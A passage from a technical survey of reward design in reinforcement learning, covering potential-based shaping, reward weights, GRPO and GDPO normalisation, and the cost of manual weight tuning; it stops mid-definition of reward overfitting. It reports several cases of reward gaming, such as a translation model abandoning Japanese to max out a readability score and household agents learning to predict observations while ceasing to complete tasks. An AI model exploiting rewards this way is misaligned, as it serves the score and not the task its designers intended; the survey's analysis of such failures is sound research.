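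Some agents with the shortest-path potential failed on a simpler grid, which had a wall instead of lava. With a narrower view, they got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was that a negative potential gives a small reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to penalize standing still, but this did not solve the problem.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial estimates of return are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best achievable return from each state as its potential, so the best action always earned 0 and every other action earned less. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's return and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It learned quickly when the estimates began at 0, but with estimates of 1 or −1 it did not converge within 100,000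 steps. If the estimates start too high, even the best action earns less than expected, and the agent goes back to trying the others. If they start too low, a poor action can earn more than expected, and the agent repeats it.

Adding the right constant to the potential corrects this mismatch. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of policies as long as final states keep a potential of zero, but it can determine whether training works. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, a neural network solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested. The designer may therefore have removed a dangerous weight but still have to tune the constant.

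*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune, and this may matter more to a designer with many weights to set.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for clinical decisions, points out that the guarantee assumes a base reward, in its case patient mortality, that already defines ideal behaviour. If the delivery robot's collision weight is too low, a good potential will speed up its learning, but the robot will still learn to drive recklessly.

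### Shaping in research on self-driving cars

Researchers often add shaping rewards without identifying them as such. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and judged that 13 used shaping and two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These are hints about how to drive well, and each can be wrong in some situation. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

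Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these reported that its car did not take the best line around a track, partly because the reward kept it in the centre.

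Without the separation, nobody can tell whether a car crashes because the algorithm optimised poorly or because the reward favoured the wrong policy. Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance that training can reach, and a designer who sees only the faster learning will think it has helped. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two rewards separately and reporting the return with and without shaping. Their classification involved judgment, since the papers did not define a true reward, and the survey predates the recent work on automatic shaping. The evidence on missing guarantees is harder to dispute, because it depends on what the papers contain. (Most of the rewards they could check also ranked a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked.)

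A large penalty can also stop learning early in training. If a car that still drives badly is penalized heavily for every collision, it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that training ends with the reward the designer wants.

### Learning the shaping reward

Writing a good potential requires knowledge of the task, so recent work tries to learn one. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns the formula for a potential and its numerical parameters from a few robot demonstrations. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) needs only a written description of the goal and images from the environment. A small vision-language model picks the image closer to the goal from each pair it is shown. A second network learns from these choices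 to score images, and the score becomes the potential. The method caps the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for success, so that the total reward on the last step is still positive when the agent finishes the task.

This sped up learning in two sets of robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, even though the small model made labelling errors. Such errors could change the goal if the scores served directly as the reward. Müller and Kudenko argue that when the scores are used in a potential, the errors only reduce the gain in speed. The errors do leave the best policy unchanged, but the lava experiment suggests that a misleading potential can also change what an agent does while it is still learning.

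The potential also changes during training as new labels arrive. A 2012 extension of the theorem covers this if each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Müller and Kudenko instead recompute all stored rewards with the latest potential. According to Bahrpeyma's analysis, this gives the learner a series of slightly different problems. Each has the same best policy as the original task, but the theorem doesn't cover how well an algorithm learns when the problem keeps changing.

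Extensions of the theorem need care, too. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method, proposed in 2015, for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and reports that other researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Those researchers instead proposed fading the shaping out by the end of training.

Xie and colleagues automate the choice of reward weights. In their method, MORSE, a person writes a success test and several heuristic rewards, such as one for speed and one for smooth movement. An inner loop trains a policy on the weighted sum of these rewards. An outer loop estimates how changing the weights would affect the success rate and adjusts them to raise it. If progress stalls while the success rate is still low, the algorithm is likely to jump to weights unlike those it has already tried and restart the policy.

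The jumps matter because small adjustments get stuck. In a modified task of balancing a pole on a cart, adjustment alone reached a success rate of 30%. Adding periodic resets raised it to 50%, about as good as the best weights from a grid search. On eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine heuristic rewards, MORSE performed about as well as weights tuned by experts. Adjustment alone did much worse when the range of possible weights was wider. Each run took less than 90 minutes on one graphics card.

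In these experiments, however, the success tests depended on earlier hand tuning. For the walking and running tasks, Xie and colleagues first trained a policy with the default weights, then set the thresholds so that this policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. The results therefore show that MORSE can recover performance already known to be achievable. On a new robot, the designer would have to choose the thresholds without a hand-tuned policy as a guide. MORSE also has its own settings, which must let it jump to new weights often enough to try many of them but still give the policy time to adapt before good weights are discarded.

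MORSE also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so its heuristic rewards can change which policy is best. The success test is the only check on the result. If the test for a delivery robot records arrivals and collisions but not how close the robot passes to people, MORSE could choose weights that produce frequent near misses.

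## What a reward weight does during training

The reward weights that designers set by hand, and that MORSE searches for, determine how much of one objective an agent should give up to gain some of another.

### The price of a collision

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for arriving and loses 0.1 at every step, with no discounting. A fast route takes 20 steps and carries a 10% risk of a collision, after which the robot can still finish its trip. A slow route takes 50 steps and carries no risk. If a collision costs $P$, the expected returns are

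$$\text{fast: } 10 - 2 - 0.1P = 8 - 0.1P \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 10 - 5 = 5.$$

The fast route scores higher while $P$ is below 30. At $P = 30$, one collision is penalized as much as 300 steps. A designer may find it easier to judge whether saving 300 steps is worth one collision than whether 30 is the right penalty.

The break-even penalty depends on the rest of the reward. If a collision ended the trip just short of the door, the robot would also lose the reward of 10 for arriving, and the break-even penalty would fall to 20.

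It also depends on details unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as the length of a time step. Suppose an engineer halves the time step so that the robot can react faster. The same routes now take 40 and 100 steps, the returns become $6 - 0.1P$ and 0, and the break-even penalty rises to 60. With a penalty of 40, the slow route used to have the higher return, but now the fast one does. To keep the old trade-off, the designer has to halve the cost of a step as well.

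Changing a weight doesn't change the best policy unless the weight crosses a break-even point. Raising the collision penalty from 5 to 25 leaves the robot on the fast route, and a designer who tried only those values might conclude that the penalty didn't work. More routes would create more break-even points, but the best route would still change abruptly at each one.

### How much each term moves the policy

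The break-even penalty determines which route is best. How strongly each reward term changes the policy during training depends on the advantage, which compares attempts with one another, so a term affects the update only if its value differs between attempts. For example, if every trip takes exactly 50 steps, the time penalty has no effect on the update, however large its weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked this out for GRPO. For very large groups of responses, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

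$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the update mostly follows the second.

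The standard deviation of a reward term is proportional to its weight, but it also depends on the term's units and how often the event occurs. With a penalty of 30 and a 10% risk of collision per trip, the robot's collision term has a standard deviation of 9. If the length of a trip typically varies by ten steps, the time term has a standard deviation of 1. Once the robot collides on only one trip in a thousand, the collision term's standard deviation falls to about 0.95, although its weight is the same. About 98% of batches of 16 trips then contain no collision. Without normalisation, the updates still reflect the full penalty when averaged over many batches, but its effect is concentrated in a few large updates.

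A reward can also vary widely without being informative. In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues gave each of 50 actions three rewards based on the same underlying quality, with very different amounts of added noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although the least noisy one showed most clearly which action was best.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score in the training run they plotted. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's output to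 the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

### Earlier ways of removing scale

Researchers worked on reward scale long before they trained language models this way. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which deals with the size of the returns that a network has to predict. The network learns a normalised prediction $g(x)$, and the algorithm converts it back to the original scale:

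$$f(x) = \sigma\, g(x) + \mu.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the mean and spread of the returns. Whenever they change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that $f(x)$ stays the same. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the method to agents learning many tasks at once, where the tasks with the largest rewards would otherwise dominate.

The overall scale of the reward can also determine whether an agent learns at all. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C, a policy gradient method, on a simple game called Catch. The agent scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards but 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times larger. Adding PopArt raised the second score to 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, neither version learned. Other parts of the system can hide such effects. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam, a common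 optimiser that adapts its step sizes, seemed to neutralise many differences in scale for an agent with a single value estimate.

Applied to a summed reward, PopArt rescales the total and so leaves the balance between its terms as it was. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, addressed that balance. They pointed out that designers have to combine quantities such as floor area cleaned, kilowatt-hours and newtons, which makes it hard to express a preference as a weight. Their method, MO-MPO, computes a separate improved policy for each objective $k$:

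$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right).$$

$Q_k$ is the expected return on that objective after taking action $a$. The designer sets a limit $\epsilon_k$, instead of a weight, on how far $q_k$ may move from the current policy, and the algorithm finds the temperature $\eta_k$ that meets the limit. A single network then learns to imitate all the improved policies together. If one reward becomes 20 times larger, its temperature does too, and $q_k$ does not change.

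Abdolmaleki and colleagues checked this in a small problem with three actions and two objectives. After they multiplied the first reward by 20, the weighted-sum method chose the best action for the first objective, even with a weight of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. MO-MPO's choices stayed the same. They also made the energy penalty ten times larger for a simulated humanoid that had to run while saving energy. The weighted-sum policies no longer ran well, but MO-MPO's policies still ran well.

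A designer who uses MO-MPO still has to choose the limits. A limit controls how much an objective can change the policy in one update but, unlike a weight, does not fix how many steps a collision is worth. This is an advantage when the designer has only a vague sense of priorities, but a drawback when the designer knows the exchange rate and wants the robot to follow it.

### When normalisation cancels the weight

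GRPO also normalises, but only after adding the rewards together, which can make a weight irrelevant. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and each earns 1 for being correct and $w$ for being short. If all four are wrong and two are short, the total rewards are $w, w, 0, 0$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both $w/2$, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whether $w$ is 1 or 0.01.

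Now suppose two answers are correct, and one correct answer and one wrong answer are short. With $w = 0.1$, being short raises a response's advantage by only 0.2, compared with 2 in the group where every answer was wrong. The length reward therefore has ten times as much effect on questions the model cannot answer. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general result that the coefficient of a secondary reward approximately cancels when the main reward is the same for the whole group, but generally does not when it varies. The paper also notes that the secondary reward lets the model learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal.

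Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a case in which this benefit became harmful. The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for success. Wang added a small reward at each step for improvement in the agent's predictions of what it would observe next. Over an episode these rewards add up to at most the weight, much as in potential-based shaping, but the guarantee of that method doesn't apply because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, training ended with success rates of 1% or less. In the collapsed runs, the agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but stopped completing tasks.

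Early in training, many groups contained only failed attempts, so the attempts in them differed mainly in prediction reward. Dividing by the standard deviation scaled these differences up to full size. Reducing the prediction reward's weight tenfold did not help. When Wang removed only this division, the agents performed about as well as those trained without the prediction reward.

Removing the division by the standard deviation can also do harm. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. On a test of tool use, the model trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76.3% of the time. The model trained without the division never did, while the untrained model did 4.7% of the time. Accuracy was almost the same with the division (30.2%) and without it (29.3%).

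Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training, but the cancellation suggests another possible reason. The division strengthens a small reward whenever the larger one is tied, and the format reward may have needed that extra strength because it ran only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. If so, the division had the same effect in both experiments, which helped when the small reward was for something the designers wanted but was ruinous when the agent could earn it by being predictable.

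*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division more generally, as an adaptive step size that adjusts the update on each question to the variance of its rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division also makes updates noisier on questions where rewards barely vary. Those are often the questions on which a secondary reward dominates.

### Normalising each reward separately

If the trouble comes from adding first and normalising afterwards, an obvious remedy is to reverse the order. Ichihara and colleagues did this in MO-GRPO in September 2025. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published a similar method, GDPO, with more extensive experiments. For response $i$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, GDPO first computes

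$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

taking each mean and standard deviation over the group. It then normalises the results once more across the whole batch, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

In the earlier two-response example, GRPO lost the difference between total rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2), giving advantages of ±0.71 in both cases. GDPO preserves this difference, giving ±0.71 for (0, 1) and ±1.41 for (0, 2), because each of the two rewards contributes its own ±0.71 in the second case.

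*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that normalising each reward separately can also distinguish responses with the same total. Suppose that among four responses, one earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. With equal weights, GRPO gives the three successful responses equal advantages, while GDPO gives 0.73 to the response that earns the first reward and 0.42 to each of the two that earn the second.

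GDPO does not separate every tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The normalised scores for the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are all zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages.

GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, which turns a weight of $w_k$ into an effective weight of $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$. For a reward of 0 or 1, the effective weight is $2w_k$ if half the responses earn it and about $4.1w_k$ if only one in 16 does, so rare rewards get extra credit. The designer's exchange rate between rewards therefore differs between questions and changes as the model improves. A weight in GDPO sets a reward's share of influence over the update. If the robot's designer used GDPO, writing a collision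 as −5 or as −300 would make no difference, because the division cancels the reward's scale.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that when $K$ uncorrelated rewards are normalised separately and weighted equally, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage in large groups. Giving each reward the same influence may be what the designer wants when the objectives have no natural units. In the translation task, Llama-3.2-3B went back to writing Japanese with this normalisation, and the judge preferred its output to the original model's in 68.8% of cases.

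In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO usually outperformed GRPO. On the tool-calling test, averaged over five runs, GDPO's accuracy was 32.8% compared with GRPO's 30.2% for the smaller model, and 40.9% compared with 39.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model. GDPO also produced correct formatting more often, at 80.7% compared with 76.3% for the smaller model and 82.2% compared with 81.6% for the larger one. In a programming task with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often on all four benchmarks.

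### Why easy rewards crowd out hard ones

In the mathematics experiments, normalising each reward separately did not prevent an early drop in correctness. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score in about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

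Writing less is easier than solving a harder problem, and at equal weights, the easier reward can have much more influence on training. Suppose each of two rewards is 1 if the policy gets a yes-or-no choice right and 0 otherwise. If a single parameter controls the log-odds of getting a choice right, the gradient of its expected reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting it right. The gradient is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so with equal weights it is about 25 times as large for the easier choice.

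Multiplying the harder reward's weight by 25 would correct the imbalance only until one of the probabilities changed. Normalising each reward separately changes the push to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reduces the imbalance from a factor of 25 to about 5. Even that reduction assumes large groups, because small ones usually contain no success on the harder reward.

The gap can widen because the agent's current behaviour determines what data it collects next. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Ray Interference* that when a single network has to learn several things, this feedback can force the agent to learn them one at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning them in parallel would be better. Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw something similar with a robot arm that had to put a peg in a hole without pressing too hard. With a weighted sum, the arm concentrated on one of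 the two objectives early in training, while with MO-MPO it improved on both.

Liu and colleagues tested whether lowering the weight on length would make DeepSeek-R1-7B prioritize correctness. On AIME 2024 problems, the model exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its responses before training. Training with a length weight of 1.0 reduced this to 2.1% under GRPO and 0.2% under GDPO. Halving the weight to 0.5 made little difference, with rates of 2.3% and 0.8%. The increase was clearer at 0.25, where the rates were 4.9% and 3.9%. Accuracy rose as the weight fell, from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 54.7% under GDPO, but such small differences on a single competition are weak evidence that lowering the weight helped.

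One possible explanation is that the model can shorten most responses with little loss of correctness. Every weight in the test may then have been high enough to make short responses worthwhile, just as any collision penalty above the robot's break-even point of 30 favours the slow route. Under GRPO, the weight also cancels out whenever the responses to a question are all wrong or all right.

Designers can misjudge which reward is easier to learn. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling task and plotted both rewards during GRPO training. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped improving, even though putting text inside the right tags sounds easier than choosing the right tool with the right parameters. The correctness reward had a wider range and gave partial credit, while the format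 reward was all or nothing.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues got a larger effect by changing the length reward itself. In the conditioned version, a response earns it only if the answer is also correct:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is within 4,000 tokens and correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer used to earn a reward of 1, the same as a long correct answer. Now a short wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 1, and a short correct answer earns 2, so the model can no longer get the easier length reward without answering correctly. If every answer to a question is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so the length reward cannot dominate the update.

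The AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with both weights at 1.0, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. Of these four combinations, only GDPO with the conditioned reward improved on the model's original accuracy, and it still removed most of the overlong responses. Its violation rate was 12.3%, compared with 0.2% with the ordinary reward, probably because the conditioned reward does not encourage short responses to problems the model cannot solve. A company that needs every response to stay under the limit, for instance to control costs, might reasonably prefer the ordinary reward.

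Conditioning also made the weight more useful. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong AIME responses under GRPO rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, the share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight fell to 0.75 and hardly changed at lower weights, so even with conditioning the weight did not always give smooth control.

Some of GDPO's advantage in the table depends on the choice of weight. With a weight of 0.25 on the conditioned length reward, GRPO averaged 70.6% accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as GDPO's 70.4% at a weight of 1.0. But GRPO's model exceeded the length limit in 20.2% of responses, compared with 4.9% for GDPO's.

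The delivery robot's designer could use the same method and give a bonus for speed only on trips that end at the right door without a collision. But if the robot seldom completed such a trip, it would seldom receive the bonus, and the exploration problem would return. Conditioning the bonus on success therefore suits an agent that already succeeds some of the time, as DeepSeek-R1-7B did.

### GDPO in other researchers' experiments

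Three papers from 2026 compared GDPO with GRPO while proposing methods of their own. He and colleagues used the tool-calling task, with a newer version of the same test. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs, using seven weighted rewards for qualities such as valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give stored information about a user the right amount of influence over a response, using nine rewards for different kinds of correct and incorrect use.

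| Experiment | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tool-calling accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, programs passing all tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Cao and colleagues, memory-use score out of 100 | Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 72.3 |
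| | Ministral-3-8B | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.3 | 79.4 |

GDPO was clearly better in one of these nine comparisons, slightly better in a few others, and never far behind. This is weaker than the consistent gains Liu and colleagues reported, though researchers who use a method only as a baseline have less reason to tune it carefully. In all three papers, the paper's own new method did best overall.

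Verma (2026), a practitioner, had less success with separate normalisation. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma trained a search agent with five rewards and tried four versions of the method. None beat a single summed reward in which credit for good behaviour depended on a correct answer. The results are only weak evidence against GDPO, because the versions were Verma's own rather than NVIDIA's algorithm and one of the runs stopped when it ran out of memory. They are consistent with the finding that conditioning can matter more than normalisation.

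He et al. object that normalising each reward separately treats a reward the model has already mastered the same as one it is still learning. Once nearly every response earns the reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes that noise as large as a real signal. In their example, fluctuations of 0.05 in a mastered reward become normalised scores of 1.41, enough to reverse the ranking of two responses. They propose giving mastered rewards less weight as training proceeds.

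Hu and colleagues keep more of the designer's original intention by leaving the weighted sum intact. They change only the number that divides it, using the correlations between rewards instead of their variances. The relative weights therefore stay the same within each group, as they do in GRPO. With their method, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs that passed all tests 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 48.9% for GDPO.

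*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, raises a separate objection, that GDPO treats safety as one normalised reward among five. An attempt that scores 8 for reaching its goal but commits a safety violation could therefore receive a higher advantage than a safe attempt that scores 5. GRPO has the same weakness, and so does the delivery robot's reward, because a large enough time saving can outweigh any finite collision penalty.

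## What manual weight tuning costs and how it overfits

Most designers set reward weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their most recent reward this way. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) describe the usual procedure. An engineer decides how the system should behave, writes a reward meant to produce that behaviour, trains an agent and checks what it does. If the result is unsatisfactory, the engineer edits the reward and trains again.

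Roy and colleagues point out that either the reward or the algorithm can cause a bad result, so the engineer ends up searching for a reward that makes one particular algorithm produce an acceptable policy. That search takes a lot of time and compute, and the resulting reward may not work with other algorithms.

### Seventy experiments on one robot

Papers tend to report the final weights and leave out most of the failed attempts. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) records a whole search. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot follow speed commands over rough ground. A person set the broad goals, while Anthropic's AI model Claude edited the weights, launched the training runs and decided what to try next. The search took more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds on four GPUs, and simulator hangs ruined many runs. The robot's velocity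 error fell from 0.38 in the third round to 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two rounds brought no improvement.

The effect of one weight depended on the others. In the seventh round, with penalties of 10 on body height and tilt and a contact penalty of 0.1, the robot fell in every episode. The best policy kept the height and tilt penalties at 10 but used a much smaller contact penalty and larger rewards for following commands. Raising the height and tilt penalties to 12 badly hurt performance again. A designer who ruled out 10 after the seventh round would have missed the best setting.

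The total reward was a poor guide for choosing weights. When Claude raised the two command-following weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, the reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the velocity error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. Changing a weight changes how the reward is calculated, so comparing weights requires a task metric that stays fixed.

Khandelwal and Gupta list values for five groups of weights, which make $7 \times 4 \times 3 \times 6 \times 2 = 1{,}008$ combinations, but later rounds of their search mostly changed one weight at a time. They conclude that the search was thorough and that its best result is stable. Reruns of the best configuration gave the same error, so the result is repeatable, but the reruns don't show that the other 900 or so combinations are worse.

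These runs were short enough to repeat dozens of times. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a two-legged robot to copy human movements using seven reward terms, which took about five days on one graphics card. Finding weights for a double pirouette then took about a day, because their policy accepts the weights as an input and needs no retraining. They call tuning infeasible when each attempt requires retraining. Ten attempts at five days each would take 50 days, or somewhat less because a policy with fixed weights learned faster in their comparison.

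### Seven, 49 and 343 training runs

Roy and colleagues measured how the cost grows with the number of weights. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward was

$$R' = R - w_{\text{look}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not looking}} - w_{\text{lava}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{in lava}} - w_{\text{energy}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{no energy}},$$

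where $R$ rewards progress and arrival, and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 at steps where the agent breaks that requirement and 0 otherwise. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for three million steps on every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Policies that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
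| 1 | 7 | Many |
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 |

A grid with $k$ values for each of $n$ weights has $k^n$ combinations, because every value of a new weight must be tried with every combination of the old ones. The largest of these grids used about a billion training steps. A grid with seven values for each of the robot's seven reward weights in *AMOR* would need 823,543 runs.

The share of good combinations also shrinks as weights are added. Suppose three of the seven values work for each weight, whatever the other weights are. The share that works is then 3/7 with one weight, 9/49 with two and 27/343, or about 8%, with three. Roy and colleagues found a smaller share because avoiding lava often got in the way of reaching the goal. Their two successes paired penalties of 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Pairing 0.10 with 1.0 or 0.25 with 2.0 did not produce a good policy, so an engineer who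 fixed one weight and then tuned the other could easily have found no combination that worked.

The zero in the last row probably overstates the difficulty. Only one agent was trained per combination, so some may have failed through bad luck. Three million steps may also have been too few. Roy and colleagues trained agents for ten million steps on a task with five requirements when testing their own method, which replaces the weights with limits on how often each behaviour may occur.

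However, their range of weights was narrow by the standards of robotics. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists the weights for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which run from −200 for terminating an episode to −0.00000015 for joint torque, a ratio of more than a billion. Much of that ratio comes from units, since the torque term squares a large number, but a designer without a published list would still have to find the right order of magnitude for each term.

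### Would a better search solve the problem?

Grid search is the least efficient way to look for weights, so it may be an unfair test of manual tuning. Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge and other search strategies can reduce the burden. A finer grid would increase it. Trying 13 values per weight instead of seven might catch good combinations that lie between the points, but it would raise the number of combinations for three weights from 343 to 2,197.

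Random search avoids the $k^n$ growth in runs. If a share $p$ of the combinations works, the chance of finding at least one in $N$ random tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 95% chance takes 59 runs if 5% of combinations work and 299 runs if 1% do. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a weight that hardly matters adds no runs, whereas in a grid it multiplies the number of runs by seven. However, each new requirement that conflicts with the others lowers $p$, so random search needs more runs too.

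Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next weights. This can save many training runs if the score improves gradually as the weights approach good values. It can't help much if the designer records only whether each policy passed and every policy has failed, because the results are then all the same. Recording how close each policy came to meeting each requirement would give the model differences to learn from.

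Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested an efficient search method directly. Their method, DEHB, is evolutionary rather than Bayesian. It gives many candidates a short training run and spends longer runs only on the promising ones. They used it to tune between three and seven reward weights, the algorithm's own settings (its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate), or both. Each search with the algorithm SAC used as much training as 80 full runs. These are the median scores on two of the tasks, making a humanoid travel as far as possible and making a robot arm wipe a table:

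| Settings chosen by search | Humanoid, distance | Wiping, dirt removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,273 | 101 |
| Weights | 5,284 | 108 |
| Hyperparameters | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both, with random weights | 5,913 | 134 |
| Both, with DEHB | 6,033 | 136 |

The wiping task had seven weights, and the search came close to the maximum score of 142 with a tiny fraction of the runs a grid search would need. The objection to grid search is therefore largely right. Choosing the weights at random worked nearly as well as choosing them with DEHB, as long as DEHB still tuned the hyperparameters.

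This success depended on earlier human work, though. Dierkes and colleagues set the range for each weight from the task's default, so a default of 5 gave a range from 0 to 10 and a default of 50 gave a range from 0 to 100. They argue that practitioners usually have a rough idea of how important each term is, which is plausible for a familiar task but less so for a new one. Their tasks also had a single graded score, while Roy and colleagues' agents had to meet several requirements at once. The searches still took 4 to 120 hours.

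Dierkes and colleagues also mapped how weights and hyperparameters interact in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. For each pair of a weight and a hyperparameter, they tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents on every combination, for 100,000 runs per pair. The weight for tilting hardly mattered. The best weight for approaching the landing pad changed greatly with the hyperparameters, and at some settings a small change in a weight separated success from failure. A carefully tuned weight may therefore stop working when the discount factor changes.

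### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call this problem reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data well but does badly on new data. Here the reward plays the part of the model, and the "data" are learning contexts. A learning context is a combination of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. Let $D_1$ be the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and $D$ the wider range in which people might use it. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

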